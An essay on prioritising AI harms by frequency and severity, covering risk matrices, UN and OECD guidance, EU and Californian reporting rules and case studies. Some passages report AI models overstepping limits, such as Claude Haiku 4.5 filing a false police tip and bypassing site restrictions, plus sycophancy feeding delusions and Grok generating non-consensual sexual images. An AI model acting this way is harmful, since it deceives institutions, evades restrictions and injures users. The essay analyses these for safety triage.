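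In incident records, by contrast, more severe failures tend to be more frequent. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 1,200 incidents from a public database into 29 groups of AI failures and scored each group for likelihood and impact. The two scores have a positive correlation of about 0.4. But the likelihood score reflects how many incidents people reported, and people mostly report harm that seems serious. If an AI's flattery leads someone to make a slightly worse decision, that is unlikely to be reported, so mild, common harms are probably missing from the database. For a developer ranking behaviors from its own monitoring, negative correlation seems the safer assumption.

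### Numbering and band width

Oil companies use risk matrices heavily, and researchers in that field, Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, found that the rankings depend on choices that should make no difference. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarizes their work. They examined 30 petroleum engineering papers that each promoted matrices and demonstrated one. A higher number meant a worse hazard in 25 of the papers, while 1 was the worst score in the other five.

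If the chatbot's developer adopts the minority's numbering, A's bands become 1 and 5, B's stay at 3 and 3, and C's become 5 and 1. The products are again 5, 9 and 5, but the lowest product is now the most urgent, so A and C tie for first and B comes last, the reverse of the earlier result. The sums still tie at 6.

The width of the bands also affects the ranking. Thomas and colleagues varied it with a multiplier and found that small changes could alter the ranking greatly. In the invented example, setting the band limits a factor of 100 apart (under 100, 100 to 9,999 and so on) gives products of 4 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so B is no longer ahead and C drops to last place.

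### Why organizations keep using them

The usual defense of risk matrices, as Wall gives it, is that they are easy to use, make intuitive sense and may be the only option when figures are scarce. They also give people from different professions a shared vocabulary, so a doctor and an engineer can debate whether a harm is Critical or Marginal without first agreeing on a number.

Wall replies that putting experts' guesses about probability into bands doesn't make them more reliable, and that the experts would be better employed helping to build a quantitative model. To model earthquake damage, for example, geologists can supply the frequency and size of earthquakes, engineers can supply the damage each size causes, and a simulation can combine these into a range of costs over 20 years. Thomas and colleagues add that they could not find any published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

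Nobody can build a simulation in the first hours after a user reports a frightening conversation, though, and a matrix is good enough for ranking behaviors whose expected harms are far apart. In the five-band version, anything in the top band for both frequency and weight does at least 70 million times the expected harm of anything with a frequency and weight between 1 and 19. The team could misjudge a rate by a factor of 20 and still get that comparison right, but it can't expect the same for A, B and C. And once a developer has counted 2 million cases of one behavior and five of another, sorting them into bands discards information.

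### How people read the matrix in the UK's National Risk Register

A matrix can also fail because people misread it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this in two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in total, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex. They modeled the materials on the matrix in the National Risk Register, the British government's public list of threats to the country. That matrix numbers its five likelihood bands 1 to 5, although each band covers probabilities about five times those of the band before.

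In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of three matrices or in a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. Readers of the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and readers of the text 7.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only readers of a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the high-risk corner did significantly better than readers of the text, averaging 7.75.

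The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. The average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the 1 to 625 labels. The second group still scored higher when the researchers left out questions whose answers people could read straight off the new labels.

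Most participants had no experience with matrices, so a trained safety team might do better. But the result suggests that people tend to treat band 4 as slightly more than band 3, even after reading that it is five times as much. Sutherland and colleagues recommend the multiplying labels but acknowledge that the labels can make a rough estimate look precise.

The same change would help the chatbot's developer. If it labels its bands 1, 20, 400, 8,000 and 160,000 and multiplies those labels, all three behaviors score 160,000, and B no longer wrongly ranks first.

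### Matrices and ordinal scores for AI

A matrix normally puts each hazard in a single cell, although the same behavior can end in anything from embarrassment to death. In a survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, experts instead divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. The points represented how likely the risk was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030 if organizations took no additional precautions. A heatmap shows the average division for each risk. A developer could describe C in the same way, with most of the points on temporary distress and a few on death.

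The survey's severity levels reflect both the number of people affected and how badly each one suffers. One to 99 casualties is "substantial", larger losses of life up to a million are "severe", and anything above that is "catastrophic". Financial losses have levels too, and those between $100 million and $10 billion are severe. If A's slightly worse decisions cost users a dollar each, the losses would total $520 million over five years, which is severe. C would probably reach only substantial on the scale for physical harm. These levels suit a survey about society as a whole, but a developer who multiplied them by frequency would count the number of victims twice.

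CORTEX stays closer to the traditional matrix. Muhammad and colleagues multiply a likelihood score from 0 to 5 by an impact score from 1 to 5, then transform the product with the formula

U = 1 − e^(−k × likelihood × impact)

where k sets how steeply the curve rises. They say that this amplifies high-risk combinations more than low-risk ones. In their published scores it does the opposite: raising the product from 5 to 10 adds 0.248 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. They then add weighted scores for context, regulation, technical exposure, deployment and remaining risk. For the general-purpose chatbot they use as an example, those additions are the same for all 29 groups, so the final order is the order of the original product.

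Multiplying impact by likelihood can remove severity from the ranking. Muhammad and colleagues give "feedback loop abuse" an impact of 4 but a likelihood of 0, because the database holds only three such incidents. It therefore ties for last place with a problem whose impact is 2. A behavior like C, which is severe but rarely reported, could easily rank last too.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) avoids multiplying severity scores. It argues that people can often agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, but not on how much worse, so its method uses only the order. The researchers rank the groups of people whom AI harms, such as workers or users, by severity, and calculate what share of the incidents in each category of harm fell on each group. They then plot the cumulative share against the rank and measure the area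 under the curve. In a set of 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, political and physical harms ranked as the most urgent.

The method is less free of assumptions than it appears. The curve rises by the same amount at each rank, so if straight lines join its points, the area works out as

score = (average rank ÷ number of ranks) − 1 ÷ (2 × number of ranks)

An average of ranks treats the steps between ranks as equal, the assumption Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. The score also leaves out how often harm occurs, because it uses shares rather than counts. With the five severity bands from the invented example, A would score 0.1, B 0.5 and C 0.9, and these scores would stay the same if A became a thousand times as common. A developer who used the score would in effect be ranking by average severity.

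*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* extends this work to 1,498 incidents, each rated for ten kinds of harm. Besides the area score, it calculates two indices of how unevenly the incidents are spread across the severity levels. One index ranks the ten kinds of harm in exactly the reverse of their order on the area score for direct harm. Environmental harm is first on the index and last on the area score because almost every incident has the lowest severity rating for it, and incidents concentrated at the bottom of the scale are spread as unevenly as incidents concentrated at the top. The paper warns that a high value on these indices doesn't by itself indicate greater severity or more people affected.

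## Putting the gravest harms first, however rare

A severity-first rule needs no severity weights or numbered bands. The team only has to agree that encouraging self-harm is worse than a passing illness, and that a passing illness is worse than a slightly worse decision. With the invented figures, the rule ranks C first, B second and A last. The order stays the same if someone doubles C's weight or finds that C is half as common as they thought.

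The best-known version of the rule comes from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011. Shift, a nonprofit that helps companies apply the principles, publishes them with their official commentary. The 31 principles aren't legally binding, but they cover every company, whatever its size or industry. In the Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a working group notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life cycle.

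### Principles 14 and 24

Under Principle 14, a company needs more or less elaborate safeguards depending partly on its size but mostly on how severe its harms could be. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's interpretive guide, gives the example of a mineral trader with fewer than ten employees that buys from a conflict area. The trader's human rights risk is very high, so its safeguards must match that risk despite its size.

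The commentary on Principle 14 gives severity three components. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediable character is the extent to which the victims cannot be restored to their earlier situation. Severity therefore means more here than how bad one occurrence is for one person.

Principle 24 says that a company that can't deal with all its harms at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity here is relative to the company's other harms, so a company can't avoid the rule by arguing that none of them is severe in absolute terms.

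In its discussion of Principle 24, the UN guide says that a low probability alone doesn't justify giving a severe human rights harm lower priority. Ordinary risk management would treat probability as a primary factor alongside severity, but for human rights, severity "must be the dominant factor". Whether a company may delay its response depends largely on whether it could still remedy the harm afterwards. A checklist at the end covers whether companies treat a severe potential impact as a priority "regardless of its probability".

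### Arguments for ranking by severity

When a company multiplies probability by loss, it is usually weighing risks to its own money. It can accept a 1% chance of losing $1 million because it takes many such risks and gains on most of them. But good outcomes for other users don't compensate a user who dies. The United Nations guide accordingly separates risks to people from risks to the company, and under the commentary, a company's good works elsewhere don't offset a failure to respect human rights. Some philosophers go further and argue that no number of slight harms can outweigh a grave one, but the rule can be defended without settling that dispute.

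There is also a practical argument for putting the gravest harms first. Small probabilities are hard to estimate, and a company that wants to keep its product running has a motive to estimate them low. If a low estimate can't move a grave harm down the list, the company gains less by making one.

Finally, when there are few grave harms, addressing them first delays other work only a little. In the invented example, building the filter for C delays work on A and B by a week. If the team first spent ten weeks retraining the model to flatter less, C would happen 50 times in the meantime.

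The consultancy BSR, which assesses human rights risks for companies, applies a moderate form of the rule. Its assessors combine ratings of severity and likelihood, with the caveat that "severity trumps likelihood", so a severe but unlikely risk still gets priority. They then examine how well the company already manages each risk. A grave risk with good safeguards can therefore need less new work than a milder one with none, which a ranking by severity alone would not show.

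### Why likelihood isn't the same as frequency

The UN's rule places severity above likelihood. Under Principle 14, severity includes the number of people affected, which for a deployed chatbot is roughly the frequency, so the rule doesn't place severity above frequency. Each week A affects 2,000,000 people, B 1,000 and C five.

This could even put A first, because according to the guide a harm can count as severe on scope alone, and A has by far the largest scope. But A may not belong on the list at all. A human rights impact has to reduce someone's ability to enjoy their rights, and a slightly worse decision usually doesn't. C threatens the right to life and B the right to health, and according to the guide, the severity of impacts on either right may be self-evident. The most likely order is still C, B, A, but a developer could not get it from the definition of severity without also deciding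 what counts as a violation. The principles contain no formula for trading scale against scope when two harms both qualify.

Likelihood concerns whether a harm will happen at all. C happens five times a week on average, and if the cases are independent, the chance of a week without any is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. C is therefore a near-certain harm to a few people, although its rate per conversation is tiny. The guide's advice about low probability applies more naturally to a harm that has never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

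### The OECD leaves the choice to the company

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. The guidance uses the UN's three components of severity but ranks harms by severity and likelihood together, with neither dominant.

Under the guidance, a company whose AI system has one risk that is unlikely but very severe and another that is very likely but less severe should show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". A table of factors gives a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user as an example of an irremediable harm, and a chatbot that 20% of users report for sharing violent content as an example of a likely one. The guidance doesn't specify which problem a developer with both should fix first.

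The OECD instead asks for a credible process, with public reasons and deadlines. Governments have offered little more. *Guiding Principle 24*, an archived Global NAPs web page, describes how countries have taken up the principle in their national plans. It covers 19 countries, and only Norway's plan has anything on ranking. That plan advises companies to explain the reasons for their priorities. Public explanations make a bad ranking easier to criticize, but two companies with identical problems could publish opposite rankings and both comply.

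The OECD's guidance returns to severity later, when it suggests that a company responsibly stop developing and deploying a system while severe harms are actually occurring, until it can manage the risks sufficiently. If we read that condition literally, C would meet it every week. Much depends on what "sufficiently" means, and a developer would probably argue that a filter that stops most cases is enough.

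### Laws that react to a single death

Legislators have built the severity-first idea into escalation triggers. An incident is serious under the EU's AI Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

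One death is enough, whatever the number of conversations that ended well.

The Act gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone died. In practice, these deadlines will matter later than planned. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

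The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A voluntary Code of Practice specifies the deadlines in days. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus amendment also makes the office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* adds that providers must report serious incidents with high-risk systems of this kind directly to the office.

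California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
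- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

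| Rule | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
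| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The European deadlines call for faster reporting of a disrupted power grid than of a death, so they don't track how grave the harm is to one person. They seem to depend on how many people a delay could hurt and whether the authorities can still help them. A blackout may still be going on when it's reported, so a fast report could help in a way it can't after a death.

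The two laws would treat behavior C very differently. If about 1 in 41 of its occurrences ends in a death, the rate that matched its weight to the health statistics, about six people die each year. A developer that follows the European code would have to report each death that it had reason to link to the model. In California, a death after a conversation that encouraged self-harm doesn't clearly fit any of the four definitions, and six separate deaths don't count as a single incident with more than 50 victims. Neither law would require a report of behavior A, however many people it affected.

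These laws also don't determine what the developer should fix first. They guarantee that someone outside the company hears about a grave event, which is a smaller demand than the UN's rule and easier to defend.

### One case of smallpox

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus or human influenza caused by a new subtype within 24 hours of assessing it. For other events, a country must notify the WHO if officials answer yes to at least two of four questions: is the impact serious, is the event unusual, could it spread across borders, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

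A single new case of smallpox is grounds for a worldwide alert because of what it implies about other people, since the harm to one patient would not justify one. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, so a new case means that the virus has come from somewhere and others may already have it.

Every user of a chatbot talks to the same model, so if it encouraged one person to self-harm, it can probably do so again in similar circumstances. The first report of this behavior therefore deserves a much stronger reaction than the harm in that one conversation would warrant. The hundredth report adds less, because by then the developer knows the behavior exists and needs to know how common it is.

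### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident at the AI company Anthropic shows how hard it is to rank an event that did almost no harm. On July 18, 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that one page belonged to a police website about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form as if it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

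The police nevertheless took the incident seriously, citing the victims, grieving families and investigators involved in such cases. They also criticized the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this kind of behavior along with several others, including working around restrictions to reach paid data. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than earlier cybersecurity incidents "from an alignment and security perspective", a standard that considers what the behavior reveals as well as who was hurt. Anthropic still made a large response, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says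 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The false tip would be at the bottom of any list ranked by the harm that occurred. Its potential harm is greater, since a believable tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. The range of possible targets matters even more, because the test used randomly selected pages and the next form could have been a report to a child protection agency. The ranking should therefore assess the tendency to submit false information to real organizations, since a spam filter blocking one tip in Philadelphia is weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

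None of the legal triggers clearly covers the event, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer to escape control. A strong response still made sense, because cutting web access took little engineering and immediately stopped further cases in those evaluations, although it makes the tests less realistic. Even if the expected harm was modest, the response could avert a lot of harm per week of work.

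Notifying people is a separate decision from repairing the fault, and the police had the better argument about notification. Messaging them would have taken almost no effort, and Anthropic couldn't know whether a detective was already following the lead. A developer could reasonably give such an event low priority for repair and still tell the people affected within a day of discovering it.

### One chance in a billion

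Under a strict severity-first rule, the developer ranks harms by severity and considers frequency only when two harms are equally severe. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

Suppose the chatbot's developer finds another behavior, D, with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one death in any given week. The strict rule puts D above B. While engineers work on D, 1,000 people a week fall ill, though D would be expected to cause a death only about once in 19 million years. On the health figures, a death 50 years early is as bad as about 12.4 million slightly worse decisions. D's expected weekly harm is therefore equivalent to 0.012 slightly worse decisions, compared with 1.0 million for B.

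For D to outrank A in expected harm, a death would have to count for more than 2 quadrillion slightly worse decisions, and no reasonable weight is that large. If D were rarer still, even that weight would not be enough, so the strict rule amounts to giving death an infinite weight.

The example is less absurd if the one-in-a-billion chance applies to each conversation. With 100 million conversations a week, D would then cause a death every ten weeks on average, or about five a year. Its expected harm would be 1.24 million a week, more than B's. Whether a "one in a billion" risk can be dismissed therefore depends on what the billion refers to.

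A strict rule can also fail to rank anything. If the team rates behaviors by the worst thing that could happen, A, B, C and D all involve death, and likelihood has to break the tie. If it rates them by the usual outcome, C might count as temporary distress and drop from the top. The ranking therefore depends on which outcomes the team counts as plausible, which is a judgement about probability.

The UN's version is less strict. The guide allows probability to affect the order in some circumstances, and a company remains responsible for its milder harms after it has dealt with the worst ones. But a developer rarely finishes dealing with a grave harm. Some cases of C would get past the filter, so a team that isn't allowed to start on B until C is gone could work on C for years.

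### Floors, reserved effort and gates

One reply is to set a probability floor and ignore any risk below it, as aviation has done for decades. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on airliner systems, a failure that would bring down the plane should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The regulator got this figure by taking a target of one in ten million for all such failures combined and dividing it among an assumed 100 possible failures.

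Without that division, if each behavior had its own floor and nobody checked the total, a developer could split one dangerous behavior into 20 narrower ones and ignore them all. A floor of one in a billion per conversation would permit about five deaths a year from every behavior on the list. For a chatbot, it would be safer to set the floor for the whole service over a year and then divide it. No developer can show by testing alone that a behavior is that rare, so floors are much more useful for dismissing far-fetched scenarios than for clearing behaviors that have already hurt someone.

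Another reply is to reserve some effort for milder harms. The team might put four engineers on the gravest behavior and keep one on the rest, so that milder harms never wait indefinitely. This is simple to run, and it suits problems where the first weeks of work achieve the most. But it still requires comparing harms. Suppose the fifth engineer could prevent 50 of B's illnesses a week, or one occurrence of C every ten weeks. A manager who leaves that engineer on B is implicitly judging 500 illnesses to be at least as bad as one occurrence of C, which is the same comparison that a severity weight would make explicit.

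A third option is to use severity only to decide which reports need urgent senior review. Any credible report of a possible death or lasting injury goes to a senior person within a day, however rare the behavior seems, and that person can order an immediate block. The team ranks the remaining work by how much harm each week of it would prevent. The reporting laws and the Veterans Affairs matrix already work roughly like this, since both use severity to decide who must look at an event and leave the rest of the response open.

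In the invented example, teams using the gate and teams using the strict rule would both start by building the filter for C. In the second week, a team using the gate would move to A because retraining now averts more harm, while a strict team would stay on C. Teams using the gate may still argue about weights, because a team that gives one occurrence of C more weight than 400,000 slightly worse decisions would also stay on C. But by the time they have that argument, the filter is already preventing four out of five cases.

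## Giving more weight to mild harms that reach many people

A team that escalates only reports of death or lasting injury would never escalate behavior A, flattery, even though it does more total harm than B or C on the invented figures. Flattery would lead to about 104 million slightly worse decisions a year, but no single conversation would look like an emergency. People who object to severity-led triage argue that it overlooks such harms, and their best argument comes from public health.

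### Rose's prevention paradox

In his 1985 article "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations", the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued, as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* summarizes it, that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than the small number at high risk. Suppose 1,000 people in a town have a 10% chance of developing a disease and the other 99,000 have a 1% chance. The high-risk group will have about 100 cases and everyone else about 990, so doctors who treat only the high-risk group can prevent less than a tenth of the cases.

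According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose concluded that shifting the whole population's risk could achieve more than targeting the people at highest risk. He called the difficulty with this approach the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that protecting high-risk individuals has more intuitive appeal because it focuses on the people who seem most likely to benefit. A developer probably has the same intuition, since engineers can picture the user in crisis behind C much more easily than 2 million people who each made a slightly worse decision.

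Some diseases do most of their harm among the many people who are not at high risk. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found over 29 years of follow-up that most future dementia cases arise among people at normal risk. Moderate drinkers account for most of the disease burden from alcohol because there are so many of them, according to *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*. But when many cases arise within a high-risk group, targeting that group can be more efficient, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out.

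Rose compared cases of the same disease, so his finding doesn't show that many mild harms outweigh a grave one. His finding does apply to a chatbot when a common behavior carries a small risk of a grave outcome. If 1 in 400,000 of A's flattering conversations ended as badly as an average occurrence of C, A would cause five such harms a week, as many as C, and A's weekly total would rise from 2.0 million to 3.5 million. The developer would have to follow up about 400,000 flattered users to expect to find one of these cases, so it could easily keep believing that A harmed no one.

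### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues looked for the same blind spot in the rules for reporting AI incidents. They drew up eight criteria from existing AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, and arranged them as a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
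4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness in other systems?

They then applied the chart to ten incidents, varying the details to see when the result would change. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means countries should share information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

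| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using AI; sexualized deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

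The discarded incidents include some of the most serious, such as the ricin plot and the shooting. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the plot, and in the shooting a chatbot was a possible means of detection rather than a cause.

The chart worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to assess. A single deepfake might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, below the threshold of 4. Assessors also couldn't tell from a single conversation whether the person would have been harmed without the chatbot. Both cases were escalated only because criterion 4 let assessors treat many small incidents as one.

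It isn't clear that grouping alone was enough to pass the severity threshold. Gomez and colleagues write that both grouped cases passed it, but also that neither reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each case scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to add these scores up. The escalations therefore seem to have depended on the assessors' overall judgement, supported by how seriously regulators had reacted.

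Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently and that ten incidents can't represent every risk. Ten prominent cases can show that a rule misses something important, but they reveal little about how often a new rule would raise false alarms.

### Grouping by root cause

Criterion 4 draws on EU financial regulation, which, according to Gomez and colleagues, requires firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. For AI, they propose three kinds of shared cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. A developer that received 1,000 reports of B's brief illnesses could then handle them as one problem with the model's medical knowledge.

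B's illnesses score higher as a group on the stress test's scale because that scale accounts for how many people are affected, although grouping doesn't make any one illness more severe.

The score also depends on how broadly the team defines a cause and how long a window it uses. Over a week A has 2 million cases, and over a year it has 104 million. A cause such as "the model tries to please people" might cover A, some of B and some of C, which would make a group too large to assign to an engineer. The team could instead group the cases that a single fix could prevent, and use the same window for every behavior.

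### When the alarm never stops

Once grouped, A becomes a standing condition that exceeds almost any threshold for total harm every week.

Gomez and colleagues propose responding when a harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, rather than whenever the harm occurs. Banks already handle fraud this way, expecting some losses, tracking them against a baseline and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance. To apply this to chatbots, developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set limits for sudden spikes, sustained increases and particular levels of harm.

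This kind of trigger suits common harms much better than rare ones. If cases are independent, A's weekly count would vary by about 1,400 from chance alone, so a rise of 1%, or 20,000 cases, would stand out as long as the developer could count accurately. C averages five cases a week, and chance alone would produce eight or more in about 13% of weeks. For C, a single credible report is a better trigger than a change in the rate.

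A harm that has always been common never sets off a trigger based on change. If the developer first measured A at 2 million cases a week, that figure would become the baseline and flattery would count as normal. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline. They cite the Bank of England, which requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption is intolerable. A chatbot's developer could likewise set a ceiling for A of, say, 1 million cases a week. Exceeding it wouldn't require an emergency response, but the company would have to schedule the retraining and report progress.

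### Measurements from 1.5 million Claude conversations

Setting a baseline requires measuring mild harm across a whole service. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or having acted against their own values.

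A smaller model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level. In a mild case involving beliefs, the AI flatters the user or fails to correct a wrong statistic. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion, such as that the government is plotting against the user, or makes up information. The last column below is calculated from the rates Anthropic published for each level.

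| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Mild cases per severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 22 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 30 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 128 |

The rates for mild cases are close to the invented rate of 1 in 50 for A, though they count conversations that could do harm, whether or not harm occurred.

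These figures only partly support the view that mild harms add up to more than severe ones. For beliefs, mild cases do more total harm only if confirming a delusion is less than 22 times as bad as leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected. Most people would probably set that ratio much higher, in which case the severe cases do more total harm despite being rare. For actions, the break-even ratio is 128, so mild cases are more likely to outweigh severe ones than they are for beliefs.

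The results are stronger evidence against triaging only for deaths and injuries. At 100 million conversations a week, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and few of those would meet a legal threshold for a serious incident. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

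Complaints would reveal little of this, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Users gave lower ratings when they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but those who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

Gomez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, and it combines moderate and severe cases. The share of these cases rose, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues can't say why it rose. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics doesn't fully explain it. Different users may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing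 to discuss personal troubles. An automatic trigger would have gone off here, but the developer still wouldn't have known whether the model had become worse.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 gave most users unearned praise, a mild harm, but it may have seriously harmed a few. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI gave no count of people harmed in its account of the episode. Rose's argument applies here because, with 500 million weekly users, even a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm would mean 500 people harmed each week.

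OpenAI's review before the release gave priority to severe harms. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and the company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, and the review included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had also evaluated the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. One change was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

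The update changed the model's behavior abruptly, so if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy, a trigger based on its rate would probably have caught the change within hours. The company has since promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely.

Restoring the earlier version reduced both the flattery and any danger to vulnerable users, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between them. The rollback therefore isn't good evidence that developers should put common, mild harms ahead of rare, grave ones. The choice is harder when fixing the mild harm takes months of retraining by the same engineers who could be working on C.

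### Where the Grok figures come from

The harm in the Grok episode was both frequent and severe. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

Grok generated an average of about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours, according to an analysis by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh that appeared in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) dates the analysis to January 5 and 6, and adds that the other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Gomez and colleagues describe the 6,700 figure as a peak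 rate of non-consensual images and credit it to the research group AI Forensics, but that group's report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), contains no hourly figure.

Later estimates are higher. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of its images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. That averages about 8,300 an hour over nine days, which is more than the supposed peak.

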